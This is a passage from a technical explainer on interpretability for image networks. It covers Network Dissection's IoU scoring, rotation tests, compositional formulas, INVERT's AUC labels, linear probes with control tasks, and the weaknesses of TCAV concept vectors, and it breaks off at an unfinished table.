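The sums are taken across images before the division, so the result is one score for the whole collection, not an average of per-image scores. They include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. An image from the texture dataset has no object labels, so without this rule an unlabelled cat in it would lower a cat detector's score.

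To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count *unique detectors*, the distinct concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects. Five units that all detect airplanes add one to the count. Network Dissection requires no training or gradients.

The 0.5% threshold gives every unit roughly the same active area, whether the unit responds to something common or rare. It also affects the label. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the threshold between 0.25% and 4%, looser thresholds produced more labels for colours, textures and large regions. At 0.5%, one unit was a painting detector and another a horse detector, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". Because "horse" describes only the second unit's strongest responses, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU separately for several ranges of activation.

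### What scores of 0.04 and 0.25 mean

Suppose cats cover 2% of the pixels in the collection and a unit's mask covers 0.5%. The score then depends on how much of the mask falls on cats.

| Position of the unit's mask | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely on cats | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 |
| Half on cats | 0.25% | 2.25% | 0.11 |
| One fifth on cats | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.042 |
| Unrelated to cats | 0.01% | 2.49% | 0.004 |

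In the last row, 2% of the mask is assumed to fall on cats by chance. In the first row, the unit is strongly active only on cats, but it still scores only 0.25 because its active area is a quarter of the cats' area.

A mask can be entirely correct but have a low IoU because it is smaller than the concept, as the first row shows. Low scores therefore don't justify the conclusion in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) that the human regions and the unit's activations "match only to 30%". Freiesleben bases this on the fact that even the best examples have an IoU of about 0.3, and thinks the published scores are too low to support claims about concepts in single units.

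However, the score doesn't show that this is what happened. Unit 212's score of 0.12 means that just over half of its active area is on cats if cats cover 2% of the pixels, but all of it is if they cover 4.2%. One would have to report separately how much of the mask lies on the concept and how much of the concept lies under the mask.

Freiesleben also objects that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining the choice, and the arithmetic supports him more here. In the example, 0.04 is ten times the score of an unrelated mask, but a unit can pass with four fifths of its active area outside the cats. A polysemantic unit whose activity was split equally among five unrelated concepts of this size would score 0.042 on each, and the table of results would list it as a detector of only one. The chance level of 0.004 is also too low a baseline, because it applies to a single concept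 picked in advance, while the program keeps the best score from 1,197 concepts.

The 0.04 cut-off is stricter for concepts that cover more of the image. The examples here assume that a unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the images that count towards the score. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit passes with only 8% of its active area on the concept. For one that covers more than 12.5%, no unit can pass, because even a perfectly placed mask would score below 0.04. The eleven colours cover about 9% of the pixels each on average, so a perfect colour detector would typically score around 0.055. This is probably part of why looser thresholds produce more colour labels.

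Measured scores for hidden units are mostly close to the cut-off or below it. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, found that the best labels for units in the last block of a ResNet18 trained on scenes had an average IoU of 0.058, compared with 0.012 in the block before. For the outputs of an object-detection network, where the correct label is known, they measured an average IoU of 0.84 for the true label and 0.008 for a random wrong one. So a unit trained to mark a whole object can score close to 1, but hidden units aren't trained to do that.

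Bau and colleagues claim that a different cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not the order of the networks. They don't defend 0.04 as the right number. With 0.04, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet. A stable order is a good reason to accept the cut-off when comparing networks, but it doesn't help decide whether a single unit, such as unit 212, is a cat detector.

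The ranking depends on the measure. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first. They prefer the plain count because it better reflects the variety of concepts, but concede that it may favour large networks.

Freiesleben also objects that, in ResNet, only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit, and that up to 37 units match "airplane". The first objection is not very damaging, because a network that classifies scenes has no obvious need for all 1,197 concepts. The second is a problem for anyone who hopes to find one unit per concept, although Zhou, Bau and colleagues observe that units with the same label can respond to objects that look different. Freiesleben also requires that removing a unit impair the network's handling of the concept, which no IoU score can establish.

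### What raters thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the labels on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which they trained on the scene collection Places205. For each unit, three people looked at the image patches that activated it most and wrote short descriptions. Other raters then accepted or rejected the description chosen from these, and only units with an accepted description stayed in the test.

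For each remaining unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Each phrase was either a human description or a Network Dissection label, and the raters did not know which.

| Layer | Units in the test | Human description accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
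| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Network Dissection did best in conv5, the last convolutional layer, though its labels still scored 20 points below human descriptions. Raters accepted 86% of its labels for scene units in that layer and 75% for object units, but only 39% for texture units, for which they accepted 96% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures fit only a minority of the units there.

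The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection because it included only units that already had a good human description. This left out 62 of conv5's 256 units, so 71% isn't the success rate for the whole layer. A rejected label can still be right, since "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" can describe the same patches.

A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only the most active patches. The labels also come from the top 0.5% of activations, so the test checks only whether they describe a unit's strongest responses. It can't be used to tell whether the label "horse" would help anyone predict what the unit does at half its maximum activation.

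### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues rotated the space of activations in AlexNet's conv5 to test the claim that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as single units. A rotation replaces the layer's 256 units with 256 new ones, each a weighted combination of all the old ones.

Later weights can undo the rotation, as in the residual stream. Let f(x) be the layer's activations, g the function computed by the rest of the network, and Q the rotation. The rotated activations are r = Qf(x), and a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the original outputs.

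Suppose unit A is active only on cats and unit B only on buses. Rotating them by 45 degrees produces the new unit (A + B)/√2, which is active on both. If each concept covers 2% of the pixels, A scores 0.25 for the label "cat" and the new unit scores 0.11. A rotation of 256 units can spread the activity of each new unit over many more concepts. With an equal split among six concepts of this size, the best score would fall below 0.04.

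After a random rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations in the same direction caused smaller drops. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the count fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they also froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

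These results are convincing evidence against the idea that any direction in this layer is as good as any other. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also suggest why people may have believed it. The images that most strongly activate a random combination can look very consistent, for instance when they all show heads, even though the match is poor when measured by IoU over the whole collection.

But the experiment compares units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that single units are the best directions to explain. People found the directions learned by Colin and colleagues easier to interpret than units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Network Dissection, still with the cut-off of 0.04, to 512 learned directions in ResNet18. It reports 407 detectors covering 269 concepts, of which 165 are scenes and only one is a colour. Some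 random directions also pass the cut-off, since the rotated AlexNet kept about a fifth as many unique detectors as the original. A score above 0.04 therefore doesn't prove that training has dedicated a unit to the concept.

The choice of which layer to rotate also matters. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) attribute the special status of single units to the ReLU, the function that replaces negative activations with zero. They found that a linear change after the ReLU can undo an invertible linear change before it only if the earlier change does no more than reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Any other rotation mixes the units in a way that no later matrix can fully reverse, which supports Elhage and colleagues' argument about nonlinear functions and unit axes.

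They then repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. The number of interpretable units fell as before in an ordinary ResNet-50, stayed the same in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function at that point. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matches to begin with, so their counts had less room to fall, but that can't explain why ConvNeXt's count rose. Bau and colleagues' finding therefore supports labelling single units in layers like AlexNet's conv5, but not single coordinates of a transformer's residual stream.

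Higher accuracy does not guarantee that more units match concepts, even without an artificial rotation. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors. They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

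### Combining concepts into formulas

Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention that Network Dissection misses concepts that aren't on its list of labels, such as the corner of a room. It can also miss concepts that are narrower than its labels. For example, a unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count as a detector of any concept.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends the list of concepts without new labelling by combining them with AND, OR and NOT. Each formula has its own mask. "Cat AND black" covers the pixels that have both labels, "cat OR car" covers those with either, and "NOT cat" covers every pixel without the cat label. The program looks for the formula whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask.

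With 1,100 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (AND, OR, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion formulas of length three, which is too many to try. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. This leaves about 33,000 new formulas to try per step, but the search can miss the best formula if the shorter formulas that lead to it score badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses a search that is certain to find the best formula, and computes bounds on IoU to rule out large groups of formulas.

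Joining concepts with OR can describe a polysemantic unit more fully, but it raises the IoU only slightly. Suppose a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and each concept covers 2%. "Cat" scores 0.11. "Cat OR car" describes all of the unit's strong responses but scores only 0.125, because the larger label area cancels most of the gain. Adding an AND that halved this label area while still covering the whole mask would double the score. When the active area is this small, narrow formulas therefore tend to score higher.

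Bykov and colleagues found that longer formulas fit the highlighted pixels better on the last block of ResNet18. The average IoU rose from 0.058 for single concepts to 0.076 for formulas of two concepts and 0.085 for three. It could not have fallen, because the longer search can always fall back on the best shorter formula. The longer formulas did not separate the images any better. The chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.83 and then 0.82.

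Formulas can only combine concepts that people have labelled, so a formula for Broden can describe the corner of a room only if some combination of its concepts happens to pick out corners. The method also needs outlines of every concept and, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, applies mainly to convolutional units. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the hand-drawn outlines with masks from a segmentation model.

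### Ranking images instead of comparing masks

Outlining objects is slow work, and many units output a single number with no position to compare with an outline. Bykov and colleagues designed their method, INVERT, to need only a list of which concepts each image contains. It reduces a unit's activation to one number per image, by averaging if the unit has a map, and scores a concept by the second measure just described:

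AUC = (number of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation) / (number of all pairs)

Each pair consists of one image with the concept and one without. If three cat images have activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two other images have 0.5 and 0.2, the cat image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A unit unrelated to cats would get about 0.5 however rare cats are, which makes the AUC easier to interpret than an IoU. INVERT searches formulas as Mu and Andreas do, but it combines yes-or-no labels for whole images instead of masks, which takes much less computation.

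The Mann–Whitney test, a standard significance test for the AUC, gives the probability of a score at least this far from 0.5 if the unit were unrelated to the concept. For neuron 592 in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels had p-values below 0.005. The test is a real improvement on Network Dissection's unexplained cutoff of 0.04, but it is still easy to pass. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class and 49,950 others, so an AUC of 0.58 is already significant at the 5% level. The test also assumes that the label was chosen in advance. INVERT picks the best of 1,473 classes and broader categories, and about 74 of these would pass at the 5% level even for a unit unrelated to all of them.

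Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units, whose correct label is the class they predict.

| Network | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN (outlines objects) | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN (outlines objects) | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet18 (classifies images) | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet (classifies images) | 19.7% | 82.2% |
| DenseNet161 (classifies images) | 19.1% | 86.9% |

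The large differences come from the classifiers, whose outputs are single numbers rather than maps, and whose label masks were only rectangles around the objects. Network Dissection was not designed for such units. On the two networks that produce maps, the methods are about equally accurate, which is a good result for INVERT because it used no masks.

For hidden units, the two methods often choose different labels. In the last block of ResNet18, the labels with the best AUC had an average IoU of just 0.006. In the block before, Bykov and colleagues highlight unit 205, which is labelled "car" using IoU and "ocean" using AUC. The images that activate it most fit "ocean" better, even though that label has an IoU of zero. One hand-picked unit doesn't prove that AUC is better in general, and INVERT's averages discard position, which IoU uses. Very narrow labels also tend to score well on AUC,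 so Bykov and colleagues let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover.

INVERT makes the vocabulary easier to extend, since a new concept needs only a set of example images. Some images in ImageNet have Chinese watermarks, and networks are known to rely on them. INVERT first labelled one unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Nothing in the first result indicated that the label was wrong. The researchers found the right one because they already suspected watermarks and added the concept.

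### Vision transformers

A neuron in a vision transformer has one activation for each patch, so one could arrange the 196 activations as a 14 by 14 map and compute an IoU as usual. But because of attention, an activation at one patch may depend on something at the other end of the picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the reason isolated concepts are hard to locate in these networks.

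INVERT avoids the problem because it ignores position. In one test, Bykov and colleagues found the neurons in a vision transformer that best matched the ImageNet concepts "boat", "house" and "lakeside". They scaled the three activations to lie between 0 and 1 and took the smallest, which is high only if all three are high. On a different collection of photographs, this value was a better detector of boathouses than any of the three neurons alone. This result is better evidence for the labels than a high score on the images used to choose them, though the evidence covers only a few hand-built combinations.

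The review also describes NeSyViT, which changes the network instead of the score. It replaces the transformer's final classification layer with a new layer attached to the class token. Training penalises the new layer for having many active neurons and pushes each activation towards 0 or 1. A separate algorithm turns the resulting yes-or-no values into logical rules for the classes. This gives much cleaner concepts to label, but they belong to a layer that the original network didn't have, and the neurons in the earlier blocks remain unexplained.

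*From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the neurons of several vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which needs a list of words and any set of images, but no concept labels. Since some neurons may not have a clear meaning, the paper analyses only neurons whose similarity to their best-matching word exceeds a threshold adapted to the similarity scores.

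## How linear probes and concept vectors test a whole layer

Network Dissection and INVERT match one unit at a time to a concept, but a network can also spread a concept over many units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argue in *Net2Vec* that this is likely because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in the scenes the network has to handle.

Methods that test a whole layer start from a concept instead of a unit. They measure how well one can detect a concept, such as cats, from all the layer's activations together, and they also produce a direction in activation space. This changes the amount of computation too, because the researcher fits one small classifier per concept, however many units the layer has.

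### Single units against combinations

Fong and Vedaldi compared single units with combinations in AlexNet, using Broden's labels. For each concept they found the best single unit, much as Network Dissection does, with the same 0.5% threshold. They then learned one weight per unit, so that a weighted sum of all the thresholded maps would mark the concept's pixels:

M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

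The term 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] is 1 where the map of unit k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the pixels above one half form the predicted mask. In a separate classification test, the weights combined the units' average activations to predict whether an image contained the concept. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit on held-out images.

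| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying whole images | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single unit is a weighted combination in which all the other units have zero weight, so a combination should do worse than a single unit only if the fitting goes wrong. Fong and Vedaldi traced these cases mostly to concepts with few example images and to very small objects. In conv5, 103 of the 133 concepts that failed the classification test had at most 20 examples.

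Most concepts needed several units but not the whole layer. For marking a concept's pixels using conv5, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Concepts also shared units. Unit 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of conv1 units were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. Some of this sharing was unavoidable, since there were about 11 concepts per conv1 unit.

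Single units still matter, since units with a higher individual IoU tended to get larger weights for 82% of the concepts in conv5. Part of the combinations' advantage could also come from the fitting, because each combination has 256 weights to adjust to the labels. Testing on held-out images rules out simple memorisation, but fitting may still produce, for example, a cat detector that the rest of the network never uses.

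### Linear probes

A *linear probe* applies the same idea to a layer's raw activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Probing a layer takes three steps.

1. Run labelled images through the network and record the activations h of one layer for each image.
2. Train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from h. The softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. Only W and b change, and the network's own weights stay fixed.
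3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on images that it did not train on.

The last step is essential because layers are large. The final block of ResNet-50 outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers per image. When there are more numbers per image than training images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training images perfectly, even if the labels are random. Alain and Bengio reduced this risk by pooling each channel into a single number, which leaves 2,048.

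When the probes predicted the 1,000 ImageNet classes on ResNet-50, their error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. Pooling leaves only three numbers at the input, one per colour, so part of this drop may come from the growing number of channels. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, and the number of channels can't explain that drop.

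A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the earlier layers it is computed from. Probes do better on later layers because the network gradually puts the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible a concept is, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

### What high accuracy leaves open

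A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a layer has one unit for stripes and one for grass, and the "zebra" score is twice the activation of the stripes unit. A probe can detect grass perfectly from this layer, but changing the grass unit would not affect the score. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses.

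A probe can do well even on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, because even random filters followed by a nonlinear function can make digits easier to separate. So one should fit the same probe to a copy of the network with random weights, and attribute only the difference in accuracy to training.

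A control task tests how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

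A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

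Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may simply be easier to identify from the first layer.

That explanation points to a weakness of control tasks that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) discusses. Accuracy on a control task depends on the layer as well as the probe, because the layer affects how well the probe can memorise. The probe tested in that paper scored 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* nevertheless presents selectivity as evidence that a layer encodes the property being probed. Selectivity is more useful as a warning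 sign, since a low value is a reason to distrust the probe but a high value is only weak evidence about the layer.

None of these selectivity figures come from vision networks, and the method needs some adaptation for images. Unlike words, each photograph usually appears only once, so no probe could predict a random label for a new photograph. One could instead give each ImageNet class a random label and test how well the probe memorises these labels.

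### TCAV: from a probe to a derivative

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tried to measure whether a network uses a concept, as well as whether the concept is present in a layer. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), estimates how a class score would change if the layer's activations moved slightly towards the concept. The following steps test whether stripes matter for "zebra".

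1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 images of the concept.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) v has length 1, is at right angles to the classifier's boundary, and points towards the striped images.
3. For each zebra photograph x, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations, and take its product with the vector: S(x) = ∇h(x) · v. This is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes along v.
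4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure with other random images, and compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random images alone.

In a layer with two units, the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph might be (0.2, −0.1) and the concept vector (0.6, 0.8). The derivative along the vector is then 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. Moving the activations by 0.1 along the vector would raise the zebra score by about 0.004, so this photograph counts as positive. If three other photographs have derivatives of 0.5, 0.01 and −0.3, three of the four are positive and the TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75.

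The score would still be 0.75 if the 0.5 were 0.0001, because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives. Each class score is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the layer just before it, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every image, and the TCAV score for any one vector can only be 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the derivatives instead.

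Step 5 is necessary because any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues typically retrained the vector 500 times with different random images, and kept a result only if a t-test showed that the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. This discarded a spurious result in which dots seemed important for zebras. However, the test only checks whether there is any effect, and with 500 runs even a very small effect can pass. If the scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 passes easily.

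The chance level for the score isn't always 0.5. Swapping two random sets of images reverses the vector, so positive and negative derivatives are equally likely, but a derivative of exactly zero never counts as positive. If the gradient is zero for 20% of the images, the chance level is 0.4. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, avoid this problem by comparing a concept's score with the average score of vectors from random images.

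In two widely used networks, TCAV found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", which suggests a bias in the network. The plausibility of these results is only weak evidence that the method works.

Kim and colleagues also ran a better test, using networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network the caption always matched the picture, and for the others it was wrong with varying probability. Then they removed the captions. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the picture. By this measure, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, accuracy without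 captions rose with the amount of caption noise, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. When 50 people looked at heat maps of important pixels from two of these networks, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time.

This is good evidence that TCAV can work. But captions and pictures are easy to separate, and most concepts people want to test overlap much more.

A derivative also describes only small changes. If a later layer stops responding to additional stripes once there are enough of them, the derivative is zero for a very stripy zebra. The network might still fail to recognise the animal with no stripes, a larger change that ablation tests directly.

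### When the example images mislead

If every ball in a set of images for "basketball" is orange, and little in the random images is orange, the classifier can separate the two sets by shape, by colour or by both. We cannot tell from its accuracy which it used.

Suppose a layer has two units, one active on balls and the other on orange things. The basketball images then have activations (1, 1) and the random images (0, 0), and the boundary with the widest gap between them gives the concept vector (0.71, 0.71). If the score for a class such as "traffic cone" depends only on orange, with a gradient of (0, 1), the derivative along this vector is 0.71 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 1, which wrongly suggests that the basketball concept matters for traffic cones. Adding images of orange things that are not balls, with activations (0, 1), to the random images changes the vector to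 (1, 0). The derivative and the TCAV score are then both 0.

Real vectors show similar effects. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example images wore suits.

Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, where they could control which properties occurred together. In one version of the data, every combination was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on each version and tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network, but red also had a high score in the second.

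They conclude that this score is misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in its test set, so it probably didn't rely on red. But their argument isn't conclusive, because if every red shape in the test set is a triangle, a network that treats red as extra evidence for "triangle" makes no mistakes on it either. The perfect result shows that the network can recognise triangles without red, but testing whether it ignores red would require pictures of red squares. The same problem arises with correlated concepts in general, because a confounded vector and a network that really uses the confounder can produce the same TCAV score.

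The negative images matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for features that doctors look for, using 70 images per concept. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. So they also tried images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, and found that the choice of negatives can substantially change what a vector means.

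A concept vector can also encode the concept's position in the image. TCAV usually keeps a separate activation for every position in a convolutional layer, so if all the example stripes are on the left, the vector represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to test whether a network's response depended on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left had high scores, while vectors for stripes on the right often scored no better than chance, which correctly showed that the response did depend on position.

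### Changing the labelled dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the explanations of one network depend on the labelled images. They took a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two of the datasets that make up Broden.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection's method to label 123 units with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the units got very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that most of these units were not polysemantic units responding to both concepts.

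Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted TCAV vectors for 32 concepts on both ADE20k and Pascal. The concepts were easy to detect, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles. The researchers suspect that this is because the datasets contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

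A low similarity matters less for a probe than for TCAV. If two units are always active together, a probe would make the same predictions with the vector (1, 0) as with (0, 1), although the two are at right angles. But with the gradient (0.2, −0.1) from the earlier example, the derivative is 0.2 along the first vector and −0.1 along the second, so TCAV would give opposite answers. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a trustworthy TCAV score.

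Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts in an explanation are easier to learn than the class they explain. If toilets are harder for a network to recognise than bathrooms, the network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising toilets. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the features of a ResNet18 and compared the classifiers' performance with the scene network's. Their measure, normalised average precision, is higher when a classifier ranks the right images first, and it corrects for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

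"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five main concepts in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

The gap is large, but the comparison favours the classes, because every layer of the scene network was trained on scene labels, while the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of features learned for another task. Features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results, though. A network could also rely on a large bathtub in the foreground even if it misses the small ones that lower the concept's score. So the result is a good reason to doubt an explanation of "bathroom" that mentions screen doors, but a weaker reason to doubt one that mentions toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each method in only one setting, because few datasets have suitable labels.

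### Changing the layer

A concept vector belongs to one layer, and TCAV doesn't prescribe which layer to choose. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether vectors from two layers can mean the same thing to the network. Let f be the function that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

They prove that this requires f to be a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. The nonlinear functions in ordinary networks make this very unlikely. With f(a) = max(0, a), for example, adding 1 to a = 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a = −3 leaves it unchanged, so no single v₂ fits both.

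Exact consistency is a demanding standard, so the frequency of disagreement between TCAV scores is more informative. Nicolson and colleagues used a consistency measure that is 1 if the scores in all layers are on the same side of the chance level, and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for the artificial shapes and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, tested with 16 concepts and 6 classes. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. But in 23% and 14% of cases the measure was 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

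These disagreements occurred even when the probes were highly accurate. In the ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. Tests on a late layer suggested that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while tests on earlier layers suggested no effect. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that different layers represent different components of a concept, in which case both results could be correct. They recommend testing several layers, since a researcher who tests only one could easily miss such a disagreement.

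### Recent work on unstable scores

Changing only the random images can also change a TCAV score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variances of the vector and of each derivative fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the TCAV score, however, may not fall to zero as N grows.

The cause is the hard cut-off at zero. If the true derivative for an image is 0.04, enough random images will make its estimate reliably positive. If the true derivative is 0, even a very small error puts the estimate above or below zero by chance, so the image keeps switching between counting and not counting. Images with similar gradients switch together, so the whole score can jump.

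Averaging over several vectors helps, but *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that it takes more computation and produces underconfident scores, because each vector is noisier. An attacker can also change a score deliberately, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) presents such an attack on TCAV. *ICON decomposition* still lists instability as one of two main problems with concept vectors. The other, which also affects probes, is that a concept's score includes the contribution of correlated concepts.

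A more basic proposal is to compute the vector differently. A classifier's vector is the direction used to detect a concept, which isn't always the direction in which the activations change when the concept appears. Suppose one unit responds to stripes and to bright light, and another only to bright light. The best detector of stripes subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the light, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71). If a class's score depends only on darkness, with a gradient of (0, −1), TCAV gives a derivative of 0.71 for stripes, although stripes don't affect the second unit and so don't change the score.

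*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an alternative, the pattern CAV, which estimates how the activations vary with the concept. In this example it would be (1, 0), and the derivative would be 0. It doesn't solve the problem of the orange basketballs, because both units are more active on those images, so the pattern is still (0.71, 0.71). The study applies concept vectors to known confounders, using the confounder itself as the concept. For basketballs, that would mean fitting a separate vector to orange things, which somebody could do only after noticing the colour.

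## Where human judgement enters each method

Choosing only orange balls as examples of basketballs is one of many human decisions that can affect an explanation. Visualisation and concept probing both depend on such decisions, but at different stages. The table lists the main ones, each with a case where a different choice could change how somebody interprets a unit.

| Method | Decision | Example |
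|---|---|---|
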